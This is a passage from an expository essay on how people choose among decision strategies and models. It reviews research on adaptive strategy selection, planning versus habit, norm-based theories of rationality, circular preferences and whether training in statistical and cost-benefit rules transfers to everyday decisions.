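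Farah can also reason with a theory she doesn't believe. For example, she can work out that under evidential decision theory she should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and still take both boxes. She holds several decision models in each of these cases, but the cases need different explanations. Most of the experiments are about strategies for a single goal.

### A toolbox of strategies

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues think of the mind as a toolbox of simple rules, such as take-the-best and tallying. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) used a computer to test when such rules work well, trying ten strategies on 57,600 randomly generated decisions. In weighted adding, the most thorough strategy, a chooser multiplies an option's score on each feature by that feature's importance, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest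 total. A lexicographic chooser picks the option that is best on the most important feature and ignores the other features. In elimination by aspects, she drops every option that falls below a cutoff on the most important feature, then repeats this with the next feature until one option remains.

Payne and colleagues measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. They measured accuracy on a scale where random choice scores 0% and weighted adding scores 100%. No simple rule did well in every situation. When some features mattered much more than others, the lexicographic rule scored about 90% with about 40% of the effort of weighted adding. When the features were of similar importance, adding them with equal weights could score 89% with about half the effort.

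Time limits changed the ranking of the strategies. With only 50 steps allowed, the accuracy of weighted adding fell to about 20% in one kind of problem, while that of elimination by aspects fell only from 69% to 56% on average. Under severe time pressure, it helps to learn a little about every option, because someone who evaluates options one at a time may never reach the best one. The accuracy scores depend on Payne and colleagues' normative assumption that weighted adding is correct by definition.

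People seem to know some of this already. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, describe a 1988 experiment by the same group, in which people chose between gambles and had to click to reveal each payoff. Some problems had a 15-second limit and others had none. People concentrated more on the most probable outcome both when time was short and when that outcome was much more probable than the others. The four kinds of problem came in random order and nobody told the participants how they were doing, so they must have had this flexibility before the experiment.

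A theory with a large enough toolbox could explain any choice, since some tool will always fit. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this problem "strategy sprawl" and address it with Bayesian statistics. In a Bayesian comparison, a theory gets less credit for fitting the data if it would have fitted many other results equally well. Researchers should therefore add a tool only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the credit the theory loses by becoming more flexible.

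### Learning from past payoffs

Someone with a toolbox still has to pick a tool. Some psychologists proposed that people weigh the costs and benefits of each strategy, but that could lead to the regress that Thorstad described. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, suggested that people simply learn which strategies have paid off. The initials stand for "strategy selection learning". On this theory, each strategy has an expectancy, a running total that starts at some value and goes up by whatever the strategy earns. A person uses each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total:

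P(strategy i) = expectancy of i / sum of all expectancies

Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, applied the rule to an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks. Their 24 participants judged 180 times which of two companies' shares would do better. They could buy up to six clues at a penny each, and earned 7 pence for a correct answer. Rieskamp's average estimates imply that a typical participant began with an expectancy of about 52 for take-the-best and 74 for weighted adding. If she uses take-the-best and earns 7 pence, and we ignore what she paid for clues, her probability of using it again changes as follows:

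Before: 52 / (52 + 74) = 41%

After: 59 / (59 + 74) = 44%

After four such successes in a row, the expectancy of take-the-best reaches 80, and she is more likely to use it than weighted adding.

The experiment casts some doubt on the view that people calculate costs and benefits in advance. Someone who bought all six clues could make at most a penny, while guessing blindly earned 3.5 pence on average. A person who had worked this out would have bought few clues from the start. Yet Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 participants began with a preference for weighted adding. Take-the-best described the group's choices better only after participants had gained some experience.

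The rule also implies that old habits fade slowly. Suppose our participant has had 60 successes with take-the-best, so the strategy's expectancy is 472 and she uses it 86% of the time. The market then changes so that only weighted adding works. Wrong answers earn nothing but do not reduce the 472, so weighted adding needs 57 successes to catch up. At first, she tries it only 14% of the time.

Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer made a change of this kind halfway through an experiment with 160 choices. In Rieskamp's reanalysis, only 27% of the people who moved from a setting that favoured take-the-best to one that favoured weighted adding used weighted adding in the second half, compared with 70% of those who had been in the second setting throughout. But people still adapted faster than the rule predicts. With the estimated expectancies, a typical participant would have needed about 100 more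 choices to switch. Rieskamp considers adding forgetting to the theory, so that old successes count for less.

Researchers can't observe a strategy directly. Rieskamp points out that when they describe people as selecting take-the-best, they are interpreting a good fit between the rule and the choices. A model without separate strategies might fit as well. Rieskamp and Otto tested one such model, in which people compare each problem with examples they remember, and found that their own rule predicted people's choices more accurately.

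### Predicting how a strategy will do

A person who follows Rieskamp and Otto's rule learns which strategy works best overall, but that helps little if the problems keep changing. Lieder and Griffiths think people learn to predict how well each strategy will work on the particular problem they face.

As in Carmen's case, a strategy is worth its expected payoff minus the value of the time it takes. Carmen already knew how often each strategy won and how long it took, but in Lieder and Griffiths's theory, people estimate the payoff and the time from features they can see quickly, such as the number of options or the range of the prizes. They weight each feature and add up the results. After each problem, they compare the estimates with what happened and adjust the weights. They also add some randomness to their estimates, more for strategies they have rarely used, so that they still try those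 strategies sometimes.

Once someone has learned the weights, the estimates take only a few multiplications and additions. Lieder and Griffiths think a brain could do this in a fraction of a second. If so, people can weigh the pros and cons of each strategy without spending longer choosing one than solving the problem.

In their first experiment, 100 people learned two methods for sorting lists of numbers. In "cocktail sort", they swapped neighbouring numbers while going back and forth along the list. In "merge sort", they combined short sorted lists into longer ones. A rough calculation from the measured times suggests that cocktail sort would take about 17 minutes for a list of 64 numbers in reverse order, but about a minute if the list were almost in order already. Merge sort would take about 7 minutes in either case.

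After practising on 11 lists, the participants said which method they would use on new ones, knowing that they would have to sort one of them. They picked merge sort for 82% of the long lists in nearly reverse order, but for 30% of the long lists that were nearly sorted and 27% of the short ones. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so someone who had learned only which method was better on average would have chosen it for every list. This is strong evidence that people use the features of a problem to choose a method. The participants named their strategies, so the researchers didn't have to guess them.

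The second experiment tested whether people learn to think less when thinking isn't worth the time. In three four-minute blocks, 100 people tried to win as many points as possible by choosing between gambles or skipping them. In a quarter of the problems, every payoff was close to 1,000 points, so people could choose at random and move on. The best policy was to skip the other problems. The share of problems in which people looked at any payoffs fell from 37% in the first block to 19% in the last, and they earned more points per second.

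Participants might have been getting bored, so the third experiment rewarded the opposite change. At first, half the games had high stakes, and time spent on the low-stakes games was largely wasted. Then the high-stakes games disappeared, and people could win points only in the low-stakes games. Between the third block and the fifth, the share of low-stakes games in which people looked at any payoffs rose from 49% to 59%. They looked at fewer payoffs in games they were bound to lose. These figures come from 144 people, after the researchers excluded 57 who failed an attention check.

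In the fourth experiment, 100 people decided which of two companies should get a loan, using clues whose reliability they could see. Take-the-best and weighted adding gave different answers to all 100 problems, and each gave the better answer in half of them, so anyone who used only one strategy would have been right half the time. People chose the better strategy's answer in 70% of the first ten problems and 80% of the last ten.

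Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that a single strategy might have worked on both kinds of problem. One candidate is multiplying the odds from each clue, as in the example of the two towns. The result there agreed with take-the-best because one clue was far more reliable than the others. But if a 95% clue favours company A, and clues of 90% and 87% favour company B, the odds are 19 to 1 for A and about 60 to 1 for B, so the result agrees with weighted adding. Someone who multiplied the odds every time would therefore seem to switch strategies, which makes the fourth experiment much weaker evidence for a toolbox than the first.

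Rieskamp and Otto's simpler rule also fits their own data better than Lieder and Griffiths's model does, with less than half the average squared error. In that experiment, one strategy was best throughout for each participant. Lieder and Griffiths reply that both models allowed only two strategies, while people probably have more. People may also start to notice features only when the features make a difference.

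Children's arithmetic shows that strategies can coexist for years. To add 2 and 4, a child may count both numbers out on her fingers, count up from 4, or remember the answer. Ola Svenson and Karin Sjöberg found that children used a mixture of strategies between their first and third years of school, and relied increasingly on memory. Lieder and Griffiths reproduced the general pattern with simulated children. But their theory explains only how people choose among strategies they already have, not how they invent new ones, so they had to give the simulated children the method of counting up from the larger number after 95 problems.

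### Planning and habit

Neuroscientists study a similar division between planning and habit. Suppose Farah can take a red or a green bus to find breakfast. The red bus goes to the market 70% of the time and to the harbour 30% of the time, and the green bus does the reverse. One morning the red bus takes her to the harbour, where she has an excellent breakfast. If she chooses by habit, she will take the red bus again, because last time it led to a good breakfast. If she plans, she will take the green bus, because it is more likely to go to the harbour.

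In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues used what researchers now call the two-step task. People make a first choice that usually leads to a particular situation, then make a second choice, which may earn a reward. Their behavior after an unusual outcome indicates whether they are planning.

The participants did some of each. A standard model combines the two by giving planning a weight w:

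value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × habitual value

Suppose breakfast is worth 10 at the harbour and 4 at the market. The planned value is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 for the red bus and 8.2 for the green bus. Suppose also that Farah's past breakfasts have given the red bus a habitual value of 7 and the green bus 5.

| Weight on planning | Red bus | Green bus | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.52 | 6.28 | Red |
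| 0.5 | 6.4 | 6.6 | Green |

Planning takes more effort than habit, because the planner has to think through where each bus might go. But if the harbour café closes, a planner can change buses at once, while someone acting from habit switches only after missing breakfast a few times.

Brain scans give the distinction some support. In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) found separate signals for two kinds of surprise, one about the reward a person receives and the other about the situation she ends up in. Only a planner needs the second, since she has to learn what leads to what. But the two systems are not fully separate. Many researchers had linked the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to habit alone. Daw and colleagues found that its activity reflected both habit and planning, in about the same proportions as people's choices did.

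Scientists have proposed several ways the brain might set the weight between planning and habit. It might rely more on whichever system has predicted more reliably. Or, as the title of *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) suggests, it might compare the extra reward from planning with the effort it takes. Choosing between planning and habit would then be a special case of the problem that Lieder and Griffiths describe.

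### What a person like me would do

All these theories start with someone who wants a reward and has several ways to get it. They don't explain why Farah should use one standard on the committee and another with her family. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) starts from society instead. It compares the mind to a large language model, a program that learns to predict how a text will continue. On this theory, people act by completing patterns they have absorbed from their culture. In effect, they ask themselves, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

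In one example, a hungry woman sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she likes apples, and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. The theory doesn't require anyone to assign a utility to apples or to the friend's feelings.

Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behaviour that a society encourages through an established pattern of approval and disapproval. People can put some norms, such as laws, into words, and have to bring them to mind to follow them. They follow other norms, such as how close to stand when talking, without being able to state them. With enough repetition, a norm that people once had to bring to mind can become automatic.

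On this account, maximising expected value is also a norm. A person learns to list her options, work out what would follow from each and choose the one with the highest expected value, and she learns where this procedure is appropriate. Economists enforce the norm by rejecting papers that violate the axioms of expected utility theory, and companies by criticising managers who cannot produce a cost-benefit analysis. Farah calculates on the committee because that is what committee members do, but with her family she acts as a daughter, a role with different norms.

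Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people's reasoning varies with the situation. People often fail to use a rule of logic in Peter Wason's card task, but use it easily when they are arguing with someone. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people a table of figures that is easy to misread, telling some that it was about a skin cream and others that it was about gun control. Political loyalty could make even people who were good with numbers misread the table about guns.

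Their other main example is the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who hunt with bows. Expert bow makers did not understand some of the trade-offs in their own designs. Most people in the study justified their choices by saying, for example, that this was the Hadza way. Yet the bows work well enough to provide most of the meat the Hadza eat. Hadza bow makers may choose a design more by asking what a master bow maker does than by calculating which bow would be best.

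### How a defender of rational choice could reply

Someone who thinks people maximise utility can explain each example. Farah may keep quiet about costs at the bedside because she cares about her family's feelings. A voter loses almost nothing by misreading a table about guns but may lose a lot by disagreeing with friends. Copying an expert's bow may be the best strategy for someone who would need years to test the alternatives. Rational-choice theorists can also explain why norms are often arbitrary. If everyone else drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right, though a country where everyone drove on the right would do just as well.

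Leibo and colleagues accept that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same facts, but argue that their own theory is simpler because it has one mechanism, whereas a rational-choice theorist has to assume both that people maximise utility and that they have a particular utility function in each situation. But the comparison should also count what the mechanism contains, and a network that has absorbed a whole culture is far more complicated than the seven-parameter utility function that Stanley and colleagues fitted to their students' choices. It can also be hard to say what behaviour such a network rules out, since almost any act is a likely continuation of some situation. Rational-choice theorists face the same difficulty when they can choose any utility function.

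Leibo and colleagues have a better case about where preferences come from. Any method that infers a fixed reward function from someone's choices has trouble when she switches from rock to electronic music. Economists can let her tastes depend on what she has already heard, but they then have to specify how. Leibo and colleagues at least try to explain the change by proposing that people learn preferences from their experiences and the groups they belong to. But they have shown only that such an explanation is possible, and have not yet used it to predict who will change their tastes or when.

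Ordinary laboratory games will not show which theory is right. If an experimenter asks people to win as many points as they can, both maximisers and people who are completing the pattern of a cooperative volunteer will try to do so. Both theories therefore fit the results of Lieder and Griffiths's experiments.

A better test would change what is customary without changing the payoffs. Suppose volunteers watch strangers disapprove of someone who divided money equally. Each volunteer then divides some money in private, and nobody can trace the choice. The strangers' disapproval can't harm the volunteers, but if Leibo and colleagues are right, it should still make equal splits less common. A defender of rational choice could say that breaking a norm feels unpleasant even in private. She would then have to estimate the strength of that feeling from one set of choices and use the estimate to predict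 another set.

Researchers could also make an unusual act more profitable without showing anyone doing it. Maximisers should switch to it as soon as they learn about the payoff. People who rely on precedent should switch more slowly, unless they see themselves in a role that calls for maximising, such as investor. If the same people switched faster for the same money when they thought of themselves as investors than when they thought of themselves as neighbours, that would be good evidence that people treat maximising as a norm for some roles but not others.

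### Using a theory without believing it

Farah can reason with evidential decision theory while rejecting it, an ability that neither learning from payoffs nor following norms quite explains. She has to remember the theory's rules, apply them to a problem, and keep the result separate from her own decision. Novelists do something similar when they work out what a villain would do next.

Leibo and colleagues' theory could be extended to explain how one mind can hold several decision models. In their model, a person predicts what someone like her would do, and the prediction becomes her action. She could use the same ability to predict what an evidential decision theorist would do, without acting on that prediction. She could hold any number of theories this way, including contradictory ones, just as a historian can explain both flat-Earth and round-Earth theories.

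Conversely, people can endorse a theory without choosing by it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, those who had accepted an axiom broke it no less often than those who hadn't. Leibo and colleagues would expect this if the axiom is a rule that people must bring to mind, while their choices come from automatic patterns. They think such patterns change through repetition and hardly at all through argument. If that is right, someone who studies decision theory may become very good at saying what each theory recommends without changing how she chooses.

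### When switching leads in a circle

A person who uses several models in her own choices takes a risk that she would avoid by using only one. Suppose Farah is choosing between headphones that cost £10, £14 and £18, with qualities of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. When she compares two pairs, she takes the better one if their prices differ by £5 or less, and the cheaper one otherwise.

She therefore prefers the £14 pair to the £10 pair, and the £18 pair to the £14 pair. But £18 is £8 more than £10, so she prefers the £10 pair to the £18 pair. Her preferences go in a circle because she switches between two rules, each of which would give a consistent ranking on its own. If she always chose by price, she would rank the pairs from cheapest to most expensive, and if she always chose by quality, she would rank them in the reverse order.

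What she buys then depends on the order in which she compares them:

| First comparison | She prefers | She then considers | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 and £14 | £14 | £18 | £18 |
| £14 and £18 | £18 | £10 | £10 |
| £10 and £18 | £10 | £14 | £14 |

Payne and colleagues included a rule of this kind among their ten strategies. In their version, a chooser who sees all the options together starts with the best price and treats any price close to it as equal. Farah would set the £18 pair aside, treat £10 and £14 as the same price, and buy the £14 pair for its quality. She could shop this way for years without noticing anything odd.

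The circle matters more when somebody else controls the order. A salesman could show her the £10 pair, then offer a better one for £4 more, and then a still better one for another £4. She would end up paying £18, though she would have refused to pay the extra £8 in a single step. A dealer who kept offering trades could also take her money repeatedly, as the bicycle dealer did with Ines. The risk is much smaller for someone who buys one pair of headphones from a shelf.

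She could avoid the problem by deciding how much each extra point of quality is worth to her. At £3 a point she should buy the £10 pair, and at £5 a point she should buy the £18 pair. The order of the comparisons then makes no difference. But for headphones, settling on a figure may be more trouble than an occasional bad purchase. She can also safely pick parking spaces by one rule and insurance by another, because she never has to compare a parking space with an insurance policy.

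Circular preferences are more dangerous in a long series of small decisions, especially irreversible ones. Suppose a government treats any increase in risk of less than 1% as negligible and accepts it in return for some benefit. After 20 such decisions, it may have accepted a total risk that it would have rejected immediately if anyone had proposed it openly. It may then be unable to return to the first option, even though it still prefers that option.

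## Whether people can learn to use new decision models

A government that accepts one small risk after another could learn to add them up before each decision. But people can learn a rule for an exam and never use it again. Suppose Farah takes a course on sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that she can't get back. The course teaches that a sunk cost is never a reason to carry on with something. To judge whether she has learned to use this rule, we can ask four questions:

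- Can she state the rule and say what it recommends?
- Does she use it unprompted, for example when a patient has spent three weeks on a treatment that isn't working?
- Does she transfer it, which means using it on a kind of problem the course didn't cover, such as a half-finished kitchen?
- Does she still use other rules where they fit better? If she promised to visit a patient, she should go, even though she made the promise in the past.

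Most exams test only whether a student can state a decision rule. Leibo and colleagues doubt that argument does much to change habits, so they would expect learning to state the rule to be easier than learning to use it habitually.

### Teaching a rule about samples

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists rejected the idea that teaching people abstract rules improves their everyday reasoning. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett thought there was little evidence for rejecting it, and found that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning.

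Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, used the law of large numbers to test whether people can learn to use new decision models. The law says that larger random samples are more likely to resemble the population they come from. They demonstrated it with a large urn of gumballs, 70% of them blue. The chance that no more than half the gumballs drawn will be blue is 35% in a sample of four, but under 2% in a sample of 25.

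In one experiment, 347 adults and high school students from New Jersey answered questions about everyday situations. For example, Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good statistical answer points out that Keith has seen far fewer plays. Before the test, some groups learned the law of large numbers from a text and a demonstration with an urn, some read three worked examples, and some did both, which took about 25 minutes. Another group read only a brief statement of the law.

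| Training | Answers that used statistics | Answers that used statistics well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 23% |
| Brief statement of the law | 44% | 25% |
| Rule | 56% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 46% |

The brief statement made almost no difference, so the training did more than remind people of something they knew. The worked examples all involved things people can measure objectively, such as sports results, yet they helped just as much with questions about lotteries and personal matters, such as which college someone would enjoy. The training therefore transferred to other kinds of questions, but people took the test straight afterwards, and the instructions told them that the law might be useful.

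Fong and colleagues also checked whether trained people overused the rule, for instance by complaining that a large sample was too small. Training made little difference on four of seven questions, but on the other three, about 16% of trained people made this mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained people. Training raised the share of good statistical answers by about 15 percentage points on average. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this benefit outweighs even a 6-point increase in overuse when the rule applies to more than about 29% of the problems people meet, because 15 × 0.29 ≈ 6 × 0.71.

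To see whether people would use statistics unprompted, the researchers phoned 193 men who were taking an introductory statistics course and asked for their opinions on sport. They called half of them in the first week of the course and half in the last. They asked, for example, why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that performance varies from year to year and his first season was exceptional. Of the men called in the first week, 16% gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% of those called in the last. On a question about batting averages early in the season, the shares were 50% and 70%.

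Nobody suspected that the call had anything to do with the course, so this is much better evidence that students used what they had learned without being prompted. However, only about 14% of the students called in the last week gave a good statistical answer about the rookie, and the course made no difference to answers to two other questions. The researchers also didn't call students who weren't taking statistics, so they could not rule out other reasons for the change.

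### A semester of practice

Cost-benefit rules are closer to a full decision model, because they cover what to choose as well as what to believe. Suppose Sam has spent $200 on one programme, but another would earn him $100 more from now on. He can't get the $200 back whichever he chooses, so he should switch.

Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, studied people with extensive training in cost-benefit rules and beginners whom they randomly assigned to a brief lesson. Training affected both how people reasoned and what they said they did in their own lives. Because assignment was random, the beginners' results are unlikely to reflect who chose to take the lesson. But people who have just learned the approved answer may describe their own behaviour more favourably, so these reports are weaker evidence than behaviour itself.

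Longer training may work better. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in a critical thinking course with 284 in other philosophy courses at the same American university. The course taught five rules, including the one about sunk costs and the opportunity cost rule, under which people should consider the best alternative they would be giving up.

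The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. For instance, someone who may choose one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and keeps it without looking in the others. Students readily agreed that this was a mistake and committed to the rule. For the rest of the semester, they practised on harder problems that mixed all the rules. When they missed one, the teacher reminded them of the easy case. Unlike the people who accepted axioms in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, Bishop's students had months of practice in noticing where a rule applied.

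At the start and end of the semester, the students rated how much reason a set of facts gave them to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one question, the facts were that crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. Trained students became much more critical of bad arguments, while the others hardly changed. The effects for four of the rules ranged from 0.91 to 2.01 on Cohen's d, which is a difference divided by the typical spread in the data. Bishop and colleagues put the usual effect of successful training against biases at about 0.5. They found no clear effect for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely, but most students had rejected it from the start.

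Sixteen months later, 94 of the students, including 28 from the critical thinking course, answered new questions about the same rules. The table shows how much lower these trained students rated the bad arguments than the untrained students did.

| Rule | Gap at the end of the course | Gap 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Don't infer causes from correlation alone | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |
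| Ignore sunk costs | 3.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Consider opportunity costs | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |

The researchers also report values of d between 0.83 and 1.06 for this group, but those figures combine all three tests. The averages in the table show that the advantage shrank for every rule, though much of it remained. Some of the change may come from the new questions, because untrained students also rated these differently.

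This is strong evidence that people can remember rules and apply them to new examples for over a year, but weaker evidence that they use the rules unprompted. All the tests had the same format, and one of the researchers had taught the course, so students could easily have recognised what sort of answer he wanted. The students had also chosen their own courses instead of being randomly assigned to them, though self-selection alone seems unlikely to explain such large improvements during one semester.

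The tests included two reasonable arguments, to check whether trained students had become suspicious of everything. At the end of the course, trained students rated these arguments about a quarter of a point lower than other students did. In the smaller group tested later, the differences were 0.5 and 0.7 points. The researchers could not say whether the lower ratings reflected excessive scepticism or a healthy loss of confidence. They accept that considering every alternative would be impractical for small choices, such as which socks to wear to the gym, but they did not test whether trained students knew when to stop comparing.

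### One session with a video game

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could learn to reduce their bias from a single session with a video or a game. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not used.

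Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge then tried one of the games on business students in Paris (*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, 2019). Players look for a missing neighbour and make decisions along the way. After each level, they learn about three biases and see how strongly their own decisions showed each one. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it.

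In an ordinary class, the students also had to solve a business case about whether a racing team should enter a race. Racing looked attractive unless the engine was likely to fail. One graph showed the temperatures in earlier races where the engine had failed, and another showed the temperatures in races where it had not. Only students who compared the two graphs could see that failure was almost certain at that day's temperature. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told the students it was connected to the game.

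Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had already played the game and 108 had not. Of those who had played, 59% chose to race, compared with 72% of the others. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, the published version of the paper, describes this as a 19% reduction, which matches the raw figures, while the accepted manuscript gave 29%.

This study tests unprompted use and transfer together better than most do. Its main weakness is that students chose when to play the game. Those who played before the case scored slightly higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, perhaps because the game had helped them or because more careful students signed up early. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained when they controlled for this score and for students' grades. The effect was also present among the 50 students who played within a day of the case.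 Half of those who played before it chose to race, compared with 86% of those who played after it.

The evidence on how long the effect lasts is less clear. Of the students who had played at most 11 days before the case, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of the 57 students who had played 43 to 52 days before it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but so could the difference between 63% and the 72% of untrained students who chose to race. The study therefore doesn't establish that any effect remained after six weeks.

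We also can't tell from the case whether trained students weighed the evidence better or had only become more cautious, because withdrawing was both the best solution and the cautious one. In an article for PsyPost, the researchers answer the worry about overcorrection by pointing out that training led more students to the best solution, but greater caution could have had the same effect. They did find that lower confidence did not explain the effect, and that trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing. A more direct test would add a second case in which the first impression is to withdraw but the full data favour racing. Training would make students race more often in that case if it had taught them to look for evidence against their first impression, and less often if it had only made them more cautious.

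### Strategies discovered by computer

Many courses teach people the rules of logic, probability and expected utility theory. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) think these courses have had limited success because calculating the expected utility of every plan takes too long in complex situations. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, they used the theory of resource rationality to find a better strategy, then built a computer tutor to teach it.

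In the task, people move a spider through a web in three steps and receive a reward or penalty at each. The amounts are $2 or $4 for the first step, $4 or $8 for the second and $24 or $48 for the third, and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. People can pay $1 to look at any location before they move.

A simplified web with two routes shows why they should start at the end. Suppose a player can look at only one location. If it contains a gain, she takes that route. If it contains a loss, she takes the other route, which is worth nothing on average. The value of looking is therefore half of the average gain, minus the dollar:

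Last location: 0.5 × $36 − $1 = $17

First location: 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The computer's strategy for the full web was to look at the final locations first and stop as soon as it found a gain of $48. The tutor taught people this strategy by making them wait whenever they looked in the wrong place and highlighting where they should have looked. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best strategy scores 100, people who had practised with the tutor later scored 94 without its help. Those who had practised alone scored 77, and those who had received feedback only on their moves scored 74. The difference between practising with the tutor and practising alone was a Cohen's d of 0.59.

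People also used the strategy to plan flights, in a task with five steps, a different story and information that cost three times as much. Those who had trained with the tutor scored 75, compared with 58 for those who had practised alone (d = 0.44). In another experiment, people who took the flight test a day after training with the tutor scored 81. That is a good result for transfer, but a day is a short delay, and later rewards were again the most important, so people could succeed by doing exactly what they had learned.

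Callaway and colleagues built another tutor for a setting in which early and late rewards matter equally, and again found that it worked better than practice alone. A further limitation was that people in all the earlier work could find out exactly what each location held. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) addressed this with a tutor for settings where people have only partial information, as they usually do in life.

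### Learning a whole standard of rationality

Besides learning a rule about sunk costs, economics students spend years comparing costs with benefits and studying models of people who maximise utility. If they choose differently from other students, the training may have changed them, or economics may attract people who already thought that way. The question became well known after Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that economics students cooperated less than others in a game where a player gains by betraying their partner.

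Larrick and colleagues' experiment separates the two explanations only for the effects of a brief lesson, since nobody had randomly assigned the extensively trained group to their years of study. A study by Fong and colleagues has a similar limitation. They asked why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after a superb meal is usually disappointed. Almost no students without statistical training answered that the first meal might have been lucky, but 80% of a group made up mostly of scientists with doctorates did. That group knew more statistics, but it also differed from the students in ability and experience.

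Researchers can do better by following the same students over time. Suppose they ask students of economics and history whether they would walk out of a dull play after paying £30 for a ticket, and get these results:

| Students who would leave | First week | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 50% | 65% |
| History | 40% | 45% |

The final gap is 20 percentage points, but 10 of those were there in the first week. The best estimate of what studying economics added is (65 − 50) − (45 − 40) = 10 points. Even this could be too high if students who dislike economic reasoning drop out.

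Where the change appeared would also matter. An experimenter could give two strangers £10 each to keep or give to the other, and double whatever they gave. If both gave away their money, each would end up with £20, but either could have gained another £10 by keeping theirs. The experimenter could call this "the investment game" for half the players and "the neighbours' game" for the rest. If studying economics changed how students choose in general, they should keep the money more often under both names. If it taught them how to act as an economist, as Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests, the increase should appear mainly in the investment game.

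However, economics students who keep the money more often have not necessarily become more rational. A student who cares about strangers can hand over her £10 without breaking any axiom of expected utility theory. Studying economics may have changed students' values or their expectations of other people, as well as how they reason. To tell these effects apart, researchers would also have to ask students what they expect the other player to do and see how they choose when only their own money is involved.

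### How far the gains spread

Critics of this kind of training think it teaches people to recognise a bias when prompted, but that they fall back into it without a prompt. Sellier and colleagues concede that in early research, training often failed to help with new problems unless it was extensive or people knew they were being tested. Even results about how to present a problem can fail outside the laboratory. A change of format had helped people with a probability problem in experiments, but Kaplan and Du found that it had no effect in a statistics class.

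The average effect of training is also modest. A 2025 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* pooled 54 randomised trials of educational attempts to reduce bias, with nearly 11,000 students in total. *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* describes the overall improvement as small but statistically significant. Bishop's study found much larger effects, but it had no random assignment and tested each rule with a single question.

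Defenders can reply that an average over games, videos, discussions and lectures is a poor guide to how well the best methods work. The University of Queensland (2025), describing the same meta-analysis, reports that training students on a range of biases helped most. Sellier and colleagues suspect that their game worked because it gave people feedback and practice on several kinds of problem. Bishop's course also mixed its problems. People who practise on a mixture have to work out which rule applies each time, as they would in ordinary life, instead of knowing before they read the question that it is about sunk costs.

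The objection that most of these models were not new to the people who learned them is harder to answer. Fong and colleagues deliberately chose problems that some untrained people already answered with statistics. In a second version of their restaurant question, the traveller can't read the menu and picks a dish by dropping a pencil on it. Half of the untrained students then mentioned chance, so many already had a rough idea of the rule but did not see that it applied to ordinary restaurant meals. Bishop and colleagues likewise chose simple rules that students would find somewhat familiar. In the spider task, people who had practised alone already started from the end 66% of the time.

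Teaching someone to use a familiar rule more widely is valuable and may be the most practical way to improve many decisions. But these successes are weaker evidence that people could learn to live by a model they find strange or complicated. Few people would find evidential decision theory as obvious as the mistake with the three envelopes. Bishop and colleagues also note that training tends to work less well for rules that require a lot of calculation, such as Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a credence on new evidence.

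### Choosing among models one has learned

None of these experiments taught the same people rival decision models and then tested whether they chose well among them. The checks for overuse come closest, but they only show whether people avoid a rule where it doesn't apply, not whether they pick a better one instead.

The spider task could be adapted to test this. One group would learn to plan backwards from the end in webs where the last rewards are largest, and forwards from the start in webs where the first rewards are largest. A week later, they would play a mixture of both kinds without a reminder of the training. In the simplified web with two routes, a player who always looked at the last location first would gain $17 in half of the games and $0.50 in the other half, an average of $8.75. A player who always chose the right strategy would average $17. Some comparison groups would learn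 only one strategy. Another would practise on both kinds of web without a tutor, because Lieder and Griffiths found that people can learn from experience to match strategies to problems. If people who had learned both strategies scored no better than those who had practised without a tutor, the lessons would not have improved their ability to choose between strategies.

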